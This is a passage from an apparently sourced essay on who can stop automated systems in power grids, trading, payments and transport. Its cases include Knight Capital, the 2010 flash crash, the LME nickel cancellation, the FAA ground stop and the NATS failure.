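As of autumn 2026, published accounts of AI in grid control rooms mostly describe trials and advisory tools such as GridOptions. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three uses that are moving from pilot to production, but OATI sells such software and has an interest in showing progress. According to *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, California's grid operator, CAISO, has explored using AI to check requests to take equipment out of service. A mistake in these checks could cause trouble later, but staff have much longer to catch it than they would during an emergency.

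Most of the newer projects are trials. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects, several of them on grid operation. Power Magazine reported that nearly all were in a first phase meant to test whether an approach works. In one, Siemens Energy and its partners are developing a system that suggests which parts of the network to switch on or off and ranks the options by risk. A person reviews each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

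The Siemens project aims to show that AI can produce faster recommendations that operators will accept. Acceptance is a doubtful measure of success unless the trial includes wrong recommendations, because an operator with automation bias accepts those too.

Faster studies could make refusal easier by giving staff more time to question the results. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who develops AI models trained on grid data, said that operators examine only a handful of the possible scenarios. He claimed speed increases of up to a thousandfold for studies of new data centres, which are done for planning rather than emergencies. If control-room studies sped up by a similar amount, a study like the one MISO could spend 15 minutes on would take about a second.

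Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools with Amazon Web Services in its research control centre. Todd Hay, an engineer there, told AZoM that people cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. He also wants the tools to help a person make an informed decision. AI can advise people in this way only on slower changes, so automatic equipment must handle the fast ones.

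Security rules also slow the spread of shared AI services. According to *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, NERC's rules currently allow no cloud services in this setting. The laboratory therefore wants models that run on a utility's own premises, or even on a laptop. Utilities with copies of the same model would still share its errors, but the supplier could not change or switch off every copy from one place as long as each utility decided when to install updates.

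There is little public evidence of AI switching high-voltage equipment without human approval. RAND writes that grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, but does not say whether a person approves each step. Its clearer examples of autonomous action involve customers' equipment, such as software that adjusts a building's heating or delays a washing machine until evening. Utilities may use more AI than they disclose, and RAND recommends that regulators require them to report any use of AI in the electricity system.

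### When many operators have AI

Giving more operators better tools could affect the grid in ways that no single operator would notice. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, examined this with a simulated electricity grid. Some players generate power and try to keep their costs low. Others buy power for consumers and gain from supplying more of it. The researchers measured the overall result roughly as

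welfare = benefit to consumers − cost of generation − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

where λ is a number large enough to make any mismatch between supply and demand expensive for everyone.

In each round, the simulation disconnects some players from the communications network to imitate faults, then selects one player. If that player is still connected, it can change how much power it produces or buys. The researchers gave AI to a varying share of the players. Depending on the run, AI let those players decide more often, made them more reliable, made them more likely to choose the best option, or let them consider more options and process more information.

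Only the last of these lowered performance. The grid did well while few players had the wider choice, but once enough players had it, the grid could settle into a worse state and stay there. The paper suggests that players without AI had been acting as a buffer, because having fewer options meant they slowed the effects of other players' poor decisions.

RAND's later summary for general readers explains the result differently, saying that operators without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by those with it. The paper's own account, which gives the players without AI a more useful role, is the safer reading because the simulated players choose their output by a mathematical rule and do not try to understand one another.

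The simulation contains no trained AI system, only players with different abilities. Tapia and colleagues tested one grid model and one decision rule, and they warn that other algorithms may behave differently. Their paper had not yet been peer reviewed. They measured performance by economic welfare, so the decline does not mean that the simulated grid blacked out. No player could veto another's decision, so the simulation did not test whether a human supervisor would have stopped the decline.

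According to the paper, the problem arises when AI has unrestricted options, many operators use it, and bad choices remain possible. The suggested remedies include restricting the AI's actions and using it first in less critical parts of the grid. A utility could restrict the software's actions by capping how much it may change a plant's output in one step. The cap would work as fast as the software does, but someone would have to set it before the software went into use.

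## Who can stop an automated trade or payment

Financial markets depend heavily on limits that people set before the software starts trading, because an algorithm can send thousands of orders while a person reads one. During trading, people watch the totals and decide when to cut the connection. Bank payments used to leave more time for review, but euro transfers can now reach the recipient within ten seconds.

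### The path of an order

Suppose a fund's algorithm decides to buy 10,000 shares. A broker that belongs to an exchange checks the order and sends it to the exchange, which matches it with a seller. A clearing house then steps between buyer and seller, so that neither loses out if the other goes bankrupt. At settlement, the shares and the money change hands. The table shows the path of such an order under EU rules.

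| Stage | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | The trader in charge, or the firm's risk staff | Switch off the algorithm, cancel unfilled orders |
| Broker | The broker alone sets the limits | Block orders that are too large, badly priced or beyond the client's credit |
| Exchange | Automatic controls and exchange staff | Reject the order, suspend the firm, halt trading |
| Clearing | The clearing firm or clearing house | Set limits on positions, ask the exchange to suspend the firm |
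| Between trade and settlement | The exchange, if its rules allow | Cancel the trade |
| After settlement | Nobody | A new trade or a court claim can only compensate for it |

The exchange has the widest view of the market. The EU regulation on trading venues says it must be able to suspend a firm from trading, either on its own initiative or at the request of the firm, its clearing firm, a regulator, or a clearing house whose rules provide for such requests. The exchange must also be able to delete a firm's unfilled orders when the firm's own systems cannot.

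In principle, each of these parties can stop the whole order, but the first three stages can be over in a fraction of a second, and only automatic vetoes work that fast.

### The broker's exclusive control

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to block certain orders before they enter the market. Its Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, whether they trade for themselves or let customers use their connection. Their controls must block any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit, and any order that looks erroneous because of its price or size or because it duplicates an earlier one.

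The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires a broker's risk controls to stay under its "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and that only the broker may adjust them during the day. A fund that wants a higher credit limit at 11 a.m. has to ask the broker for it. The broker cannot hand this power to anyone else, even a sister company.

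The rule deliberately gives the veto to the broker alone, because customers have an interest in loosening limits that could block a profitable trade, and the broker is answerable if their orders go wrong. The one exception is that a broker may assign particular regulatory checks by written contract to another broker that knows the final customer better. The first broker remains responsible for whether those checks work, and it cannot assign the financial limits.

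Brokers may use software from an exchange or another supplier, provided the supplier is independent of the customer. The staff guidance warns that a broker may not just take the supplier's word that the software works. *Market Access*, published by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding them. Some let a trading system set their limits for bond orders and were not sure what those limits were. Those brokers had the formal power to stop an order but lacked the information to use it.

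Under the guidance, a broker may rely on human checks only if a person handles the order manually until it is executed. If any electronic system helps execute the order, the broker must use automated checks.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

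Knight's order router, SMARS, took a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

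In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When customers' orders arrived carrying the signal, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no way to detect that the parent orders had been filled.

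Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff, naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

After the opening, senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in an account that held unexplained trades. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not easily trace them. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started Power Peg as well.

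Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, SMARS had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

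The staff noticed the problem early but took too long to understand it. They could have stopped it without a diagnosis, because disconnecting SMARS would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and had given technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Without such guidance, a technician would have had to act on a suspicion to cut off a system that carried at least 1 per cent of US share trading. If the router had been working properly, disconnecting it would have been an expensive mistake attributable to that technician.

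An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to decide. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, at about $2.5 million a second, that limit would have been reached in the first second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

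Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The firm's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself failed.

### What a kill function stops

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange. The regulation calls this emergency stop *kill functionality*. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all unfilled orders at once.

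A kill function in this narrow sense only cancels waiting orders, so it would not have saved Knight, whose problem was orders that had already become trades and new ones that kept coming. Another part of the regulation fits Knight's case better. It requires firms to count how often an algorithm repeats the same strategy, and after a preset number the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. A confused or absent supervisor does less damage under this rule, because the system stays off if nobody acts.

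The regulation also requires real-time monitoring of the algorithm by both the trader responsible for it and a risk function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must reach them within five seconds. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so alerts can only limit the damage that automatic controls have failed to prevent.

When a client trades through a broker's connection, its orders go through two sets of checks, its own and the broker's. The broker's checks must be separate from the client's, and only the broker may change them, which resembles the American requirement for exclusive control. If one set of checks misses an order that should be stopped, the other may still stop it, unless both firms' software fails to detect the same problem.

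After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had them but that their quality varied. It tightened its expectations in a February 2026 briefing (ESMA, 2026). The briefing distinguishes a *soft block*, which warns a trader who may then continue, from a *hard block*, which the trader cannot override alone, even by slicing the order into smaller pieces. ESMA also asks firms to add up child orders and compare the total with the parent order, a check that Power Peg had lost. The briefing is not binding, but national supervisors may use it when they inspect firms.

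Hard blocks cause false stops too. A fund may intend to place an unusually large order, and the regulation allows a blocked order through in exceptional cases if the risk function verifies it and a named person authorises it. Switching off an algorithm can also leave a firm with a half-finished trade, such as shares it has bought but not yet hedged. Firms must therefore plan how to manage open positions after a shutdown and test the plan every year.

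### Circuit breakers

When many firms' algorithms sell at once, the market can collapse even if each algorithm stays within its limits. A *circuit breaker* halts trading when prices move too far. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close. It stops again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and closes for the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The 15-minute halts do not apply near the end of the day.

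Stock market circuit breakers, like the voltage and frequency limits in solar inverters, are refusals decided in advance. When one trips, nobody has to judge whether the fall in prices is an error or a sensible response to bad news. All four halts in March 2020 came as investors reacted to the pandemic, so the breakers stopped much trading that had a real cause. Their defenders accept this because a 15-minute halt does little harm and gives people time to think.

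A much shorter halt appears to have helped on 6 May 2010, the day of the *flash crash*. The US regulators CFTC and SEC reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A large fund had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts as a hedge. The algorithm based its pace on trading volume and ignored price and time, so it sold faster when other traders raised the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves.

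According to the report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the futures market for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the cause. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause helped because traders could enter, change and cancel orders, which brought buyers back. This explanation is plausible, since the pause interrupted a loop in which each sale at a lower price prompted another. However, CME had an interest in praising its own control, and one episode cannot prove that prices would otherwise have kept falling. The fund's algorithm had not changed, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash,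 say regulators* reported that it kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising.

The pause covered only futures, so individual shares kept trading. Some sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The old market-wide breaker did not trip because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent threshold. Exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from where the shares had been trading, and regulators added automatic limits for individual shares. The algorithms of 2010 followed programmed rules, and the official explanation of the crash does not depend on AI.

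### The nickel trades of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) used the same power on a far larger scale. In the early hours of 8 March 2022, the price of nickel passed $100,000 a tonne, about twice the previous evening's close. Some companies had sold nickel they did not yet own and faced enormous losses. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. Around midday it announced it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

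People made this decision without AI. Control was also highly concentrated, because a few executives at one company could undo the trades of everyone in the market, and no broker, buyer or seller could stop them.

The LME argued that the market had become disorderly and that prices no longer reflected the supply of physical metal. Its clearing house would have had to demand about $19.7 billion from its members that morning to cover their losses, and the LME feared that several would default and bring down others. It went back to midnight, the last moment at which it believed the market had been orderly.

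Elliott and Jane Street, two trading firms that lost profitable sales when the LME cancelled their trades, sued the exchange and its clearing house for about $456 million and $15 million respectively. They argued that willing buyers and sellers had agreed the trades, that the exchange had exceeded its powers, and that it had not consulted those who would lose from the cancellation. They also argued that the clearing house could have asked its members for less money instead of cancelling the trades. Both firms had relied on completed trades being final. Traders who cannot rely on this have less reason to sell when a price spikes, and selling brings the price down.

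The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. It held that the LME's rules gave it a broad power to cancel trades, that the decision was rational and that the exchange had no duty to consult the claimants first. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in October 2024. Both courts were deciding whether the LME had acted lawfully, not whether another choice would have been better.

An earlier refusal might have made the later one unnecessary. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls. It found that the overnight staff were fairly junior and lacked the training to recognise a disorderly market. As the price climbed, they had switched off the automatic price bands that were slowing it down. The bands had seemed to be stopping trading when they shouldn't, and the staff who could override them lacked the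 information to judge whether that was so.

The power to cancel trades afterwards gives people hours to think instead of seconds. It works only until settlement makes a trade final, and it transfers the loss from one group to another. The London Metal Exchange's decision to cancel trades would have been easier to defend if it had published a rule beforehand setting the price at which it would do so, as US exchanges now have for clearly erroneous trades. But with a fixed rule, speculators would also have known how far they could push the price.

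### Ten seconds to refuse a payment

A bank transfer has fewer stages than a share trade, and fewer people can undo it. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires banks in the euro area to offer transfers that reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. They have had to receive such payments since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. A reviewer who needs three minutes to check a suspicious payment could not finish within the ten-second limit.

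The regulation therefore moves some of the chances to refuse a payment to before the customer authorises it. The bank must check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer of any mismatch, which gives the customer a reason to reconsider but does not prevent them from paying. Customers can also set their own limit on instant transfers. For EU financial sanctions, banks check their customers against the lists at least once a day instead of screening each instant payment, so this check does not have to happen within those ten seconds.

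Fraud is harder to detect in advance, because a criminal can talk a customer into authorising a payment to an account with the right name. Software can score the payment within the time limit, but the bank has to act on the score without asking anyone. A stricter threshold stops more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. Once a fraudulent payment goes through, recovering the money depends on the recipient's bank and on whether any is left in the account.

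UK rules in force since 30 October 2024 allow time for a person to review a suspicious payment. A bank or other payment provider may delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day after receiving the order. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and bear any resulting interest or charges. UK transfers usually arrive almost immediately, so the delay is an exception for doubtful cases.

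This arrangement meets the time condition with little disruption. Most payments can arrive two days late without harm, though a buyer whose deposit is late can lose a house. UK banks also have a financial reason to use the veto. Since October 2024 they have generally had to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving providers sharing the cost. Before that, banks often lost nothing by letting a payment through and risked angering the customer if they stopped it.

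### When an AI agent pays

A customer who sets up a standing order for rent, an old form of automated payment, fixes the recipient, amount and date. An *AI agent*, software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, may choose all three. For example, a customer could tell it to keep the kitchen stocked for up to £100 a week and never see the individual purchases.

Under EU and UK payment law, a payment is authorised when the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the provider. Consent can cover a series of payments. The payer can withdraw it for future payments but generally cannot recall a payment order that the bank has already received. A customer who uses an automated agent to make payments therefore refuses them mainly by giving it narrow instructions beforehand, and by revoking those instructions if something looks wrong.

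These laws were written before such agents existed, and they don't clearly cover an agent's mistakes. A payment made by a thief with stolen login details is plainly unauthorised. But if an agent misreads a recipe and orders 40 kilograms of rice, it has used the access the customer gave it, and the bank receives a valid instruction. The customer consented to the agent buying food, but not really to this purchase. European security rules also normally require the customer's approval of an online payment to be tied to a specific amount and recipient, which the agent may not have chosen yet.

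Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is designed to record what the customer agreed to. A customer who is present signs the contents of the shopping basket. If the customer is absent, the agent carries their signed instructions, which a merchant or payment company can compare with the purchase. The signature can prove that the customer set a £100 limit, but not that the agent interpreted their request correctly.

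The limits matter more than the signature when the agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. With a cap of £50 per purchase and no overall cap, 40 purchases at £50 each would pass every check and cost £2,000. Knight's router failed the same way, sending orders that each looked ordinary. A weekly spending limit enforced by the bank would stop the agent even if a malicious web page had taken it over, because the agent could not change the limit.

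### Refusing a supplier's change

A bank can control all its limits and still depend on another company's software to apply them. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, UK financial firms said that a third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers. The three most frequently named model providers accounted for 44 per cent of mentions in that category, and the top three cloud providers for 73 per cent in theirs. Firms said that only 2 per cent of their AI uses made decisions fully autonomously, so most of this dependence was on tools that advise or assist.

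The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that their trading systems might react to a shock in the same way. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, reported in October 2025 on firms' reliance on a few suppliers of generative AI and the hardware and cloud services behind it. It found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this reliance and had patchy data. Neither body reported a crisis that AI had caused.

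Under ESMA's briefing, a firm must be able to suspend an outsourced trading algorithm unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that companies outside financial regulation increasingly sell such algorithms, which makes the buyer's own ability to suspend them more important.

A firm that can suspend an algorithm may still be unable to refuse a single change to it. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when a machine-learning component is retrained or a data feed is replaced, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody tested. A firm that runs a fixed copy of a model can retest before it accepts a new version. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it for everyone overnight, the firm may learn of the change from the model's behaviour, and its only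 way to refuse may be to stop using the service.

A contract or setting that lets a customer delay updates may not cover every update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including some at banks. Many customers had chosen to stay a version behind on the main program, but the fault was in a separate file of threat data that went to all of them at once regardless of that choice. CrowdStrike later promised staged releases and more control for customers. This was a conventional software failure, but a provider could change a hosted AI model in much the same way.

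The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, strengthens a bank's position mainly by helping it leave a supplier. Before signing a contract for an important function, a bank must consider whether it could replace the supplier. The contract must provide for termination and a transition period, and the bank must have a tested exit plan. Suppliers of important functions must also report developments that could materially affect their service. DORA does not give banks a general right to reject an individual update.

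A bank may not be able to leave a supplier quickly enough to refuse a change. If the supplier gives three months' notice and moving to another takes 18 months, the bank will have to use the changed system for 15 months, however good its exit plan. It can shorten that period by keeping a second supplier ready, but then it pays for two systems and must keep staff who know both. If several banks leave the same supplier together, the alternatives might also lack capacity for all of them.

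DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities supervise technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can demand information from these companies, inspect their premises, recommend changes, and fine a company that does not cooperate with their enquiries. A company may reject a recommendation but must explain why.

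As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of a critical supplier. This veto is powerful, and the authorities do not depend on the supplier for their own business. But they must give banks time to adjust their contracts, so the veto cannot protect against a faulty update that is already running.

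## What it costs to stop automated transport and logistics

Transport is harder to pause than stock trading, which an exchange can halt for 15 minutes while every share stays where it was. An aircraft in flight has to land before its fuel runs out, and a driverless car that stops in a junction blocks the traffic behind it. Transport therefore depends heavily on the last of the five conditions, a bearable alternative, which means the service must either continue without the automated system or wait safely until it returns.

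### Fallback capacity and backlogs

*Fallback capacity* is the share of normal traffic that people can handle manually while the automated system is off, and it varies widely. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware destroyed much of the computer network of Maersk, a container shipping line. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume manually during the ten days it took to rebuild the network. That is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible because a container can sit on a quay while somebody finds out by phone where it should go.

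Traffic that people cannot handle manually has to wait, unless somebody cancels it. The backlog usually takes much longer to clear than it took to form, because new traffic keeps arriving. Suppose a control centre normally handles 100 flights an hour and can manage 110 at full stretch. If staff switch off its software for four hours and handle 20 flights an hour by hand, 320 flights are waiting when the software returns. The centre can then work off only ten of them an hour, so it needs 32 hours. In general,

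time to clear = length of stop × (1 − fallback capacity) ÷ spare capacity

where spare capacity is also a share of normal traffic, here 10 per cent.

| Fallback capacity | Length of stop | Flights waiting at restart | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 400 | 40 hours |
| 20% | 4 hours | 320 | 32 hours |
| 60% | 4 hours | 160 | 16 hours |
| 20% | 30 minutes | 40 | 4 hours |

These inputs are hypothetical. Real schedules thin out at night, which helps clear the backlog, and airlines cancel flights rather than keep passengers waiting for 32 hours. But the last row shows why a person with doubts can more easily justify a short stop, provided half an hour is enough time to find out whether the doubts are right.

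In the United States, a local air traffic facility can stop traffic for at most 30 minutes, and it must notify the national Command Center if the stop lasts more than 15, according to NBAA, the trade association for business aviation. The Command Center is part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, and it imposes longer ground stops together with the affected facilities and the industry.

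### The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026

On 21 October 2026 a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, tried and failed to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and work stopped. He returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line that prevented the router from configuring itself. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the technician "ultimately forced it through", according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Signals then flooded the network through a backup copper line.

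The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the FAA statement in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The attempts disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The order to halt departures took effect at 3:54, and the FAA lifted it at 8:15, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026).

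Bedford said the FAA ordered the stop in case a centre failed completely, Reuters' *US air travel disruptions to persist until late on Sunday* reported. None did, and controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, and life-saving, police and military flights continued.

Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The agency handles more than 44,000 flights a day, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). At the average hourly rate, about 8,000 flights would have left while the order was in force, and the number was probably higher because afternoons are busy. Bedford expected airlines to cancel another 4,000 to 5,000 flights on Saturday, but they cancelled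 more than 6,400 because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), citing Reuters, gives a three-day total of over 18,000 cancellations and more than 1.5 million affected passengers.

Investigators have not found any AI system responsible. On the evening of the stop, the Homeland Security secretary would not completely rule out a cyberattack or rogue AI. A day later, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything nefarious" or of any link to AI, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Travelers face hundreds of delays, cancellations at Austin airport*. By December, the FAA and L3Harris both attributed the failure to routers and cables.

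The FAA and L3Harris disagreed on the details. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. The FAA blamed a bad installation, but that finding is preliminary, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, has asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of the FAA's oversight. Both sides have interests to protect. L3Harris earns roughly $1 billion from the FAA to maintain the network, and the government was asking Congress for about $50 billion to replace old equipment. The FAA first attributed the instability to its old network and not to its modernisation, although the router was part of that modernisation.

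People had several chances to stop the failure, and the burden of doing so varied widely. Suspending the installation again, as in October, would have required little more than another visit to Arkansas. But the technician did not know about the faulty line, and the union for FAA technicians said its members had no part in the upgrade. An FAA official said the agency had assessed the safety of the work beforehand.

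L3Harris ended the flood of network traffic by blocking two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised. Until someone worked out where the traffic was coming from, FAA managers had no way to stop only the part that was failing. They could either keep sending up aircraft that a centre might lose contact with, or stop departures everywhere. They had the authority and the means to act, and did so within 24 minutes of the first trouble.

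Two months earlier, the FAA had been able to confine a stop to one region because the damage was in one place. On 21 September, workers accidentally cut a telecommunications line in New Jersey, and the FAA halted incoming flights at major East Coast airports for hours (Shepardson, 2026, *Thousands of US flights snarled before FAA resolves telecom problem*). The November fault spread through a network that all the regions shared. The FAA has since switched off the signal-spreading function on about 60 similar routers, which should make another fault of this kind easier to contain.

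### A single flight plan in August 2023

The British failure of 28 August 2023 gives a clearer measure of manual capacity. At 8:32 a.m. software at NATS, the company that controls most UK air traffic, received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software was conventional and did not use AI. The route included two points with the same code, DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy. The software could not work out which part of the route crossed the UK, and it shut down rather than pass doubtful data to controllers. The backup system ran the same software, so it failed on the same plan, and both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

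Controllers could still see and talk to aircraft, and the system had about four hours of flight data stored. After that, staff would have to enter each plan by hand. In its final report in November 2024, the independent review set up by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority put the manual rate at about 60 plans an hour. UK airspace handles roughly 7,000 flights on a busy summer day, an average of nearly 300 an hour over 24 hours. Manual entry could therefore handle at most about a fifth of average traffic, and a smaller share during the day.

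NATS also had four hours of stored data to fall back on, but used them badly. The engineer who could restart the system fully was on call at home on a public holiday and took about 90 minutes to reach the site. Staff did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The system was working again after about six hours, and NATS lifted the last restrictions just after 6 p.m. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, and the disruption affected over 700,000 passengers.

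Nobody at NATS chose to stop the software, but a supervisor who switched it off would have faced the same limit once the stored data ran out. A supervisor who distrusted its output might therefore have waited for proof of an error until it was too late.

### What SMART decides

The FAA's newest planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), uses AI. The company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity, and it recommends changes to schedules and routes before flights depart. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. In November it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, after lawmakers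 had sought a pause in the Washington rollout, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026).

The FAA said its staff review every recommendation and that local leaders at air traffic facilities "can choose to accept or pass" on scheduling suggestions, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. The agency described this choice only for its own managers, not for airlines or individual controllers. The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not comment on its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

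Declining a suggestion from SMART causes little disruption at present. The tool works alongside the older traffic management systems, so if a manager rejects a new route, the flight keeps its old one. Staff also have time to decide, because much of the planning takes place hours or days ahead. In its first weeks, SMART helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, and saved an average of ten minutes on each, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). That count includes only changes that people accepted, so it doesn't show how readily they reject bad ones.

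Refusal could become more disruptive if the tool succeeds. If an airport could handle 60 flights an hour with conventional planning and 66 with SMART, and airlines filled the extra six places, switching the tool off would leave six flights an hour without a place, even if the older systems worked as well as ever. The FAA could avoid this by keeping some of the new capacity in reserve, but the airlines and the FAA want more flights on time, and empty places are expensive. All 22 centres would also share any error in the tool's forecasts.

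### The ship's master

Shipping law gives a ship's master an unusually strong veto. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), no one, including the ship's owner and the company operating it, may prevent the master from taking a decision that the master considers necessary for safety or for protecting the marine environment. The safety management code that SOLAS makes compulsory calls this "overriding authority". If routing software recommends crossing a storm to save a day and head office agrees, the master may still go round it.

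Entergy's operators could refuse an order only on listed grounds, whereas a ship's master can refuse on professional judgement. This broader veto is workable in shipping partly because a ship that slows down mostly delays itself, and it can often wait at anchor or in open water. SOLAS also requires that when a ship uses automatic steering in heavy traffic or poor visibility, the crew must be able to take over the steering immediately.

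This authority has practical limits. A ship that stops in a narrow channel can block other traffic, and a master who orders an expensive detour may fear losing the next contract, despite any legal protection for those who refuse.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for SOLAS, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, and a mandatory version would enter into force in January 2032. The IMO's working group agreed that every autonomous ship, whatever its degree of autonomy, must have a human master responsible for it. The master does not have to be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

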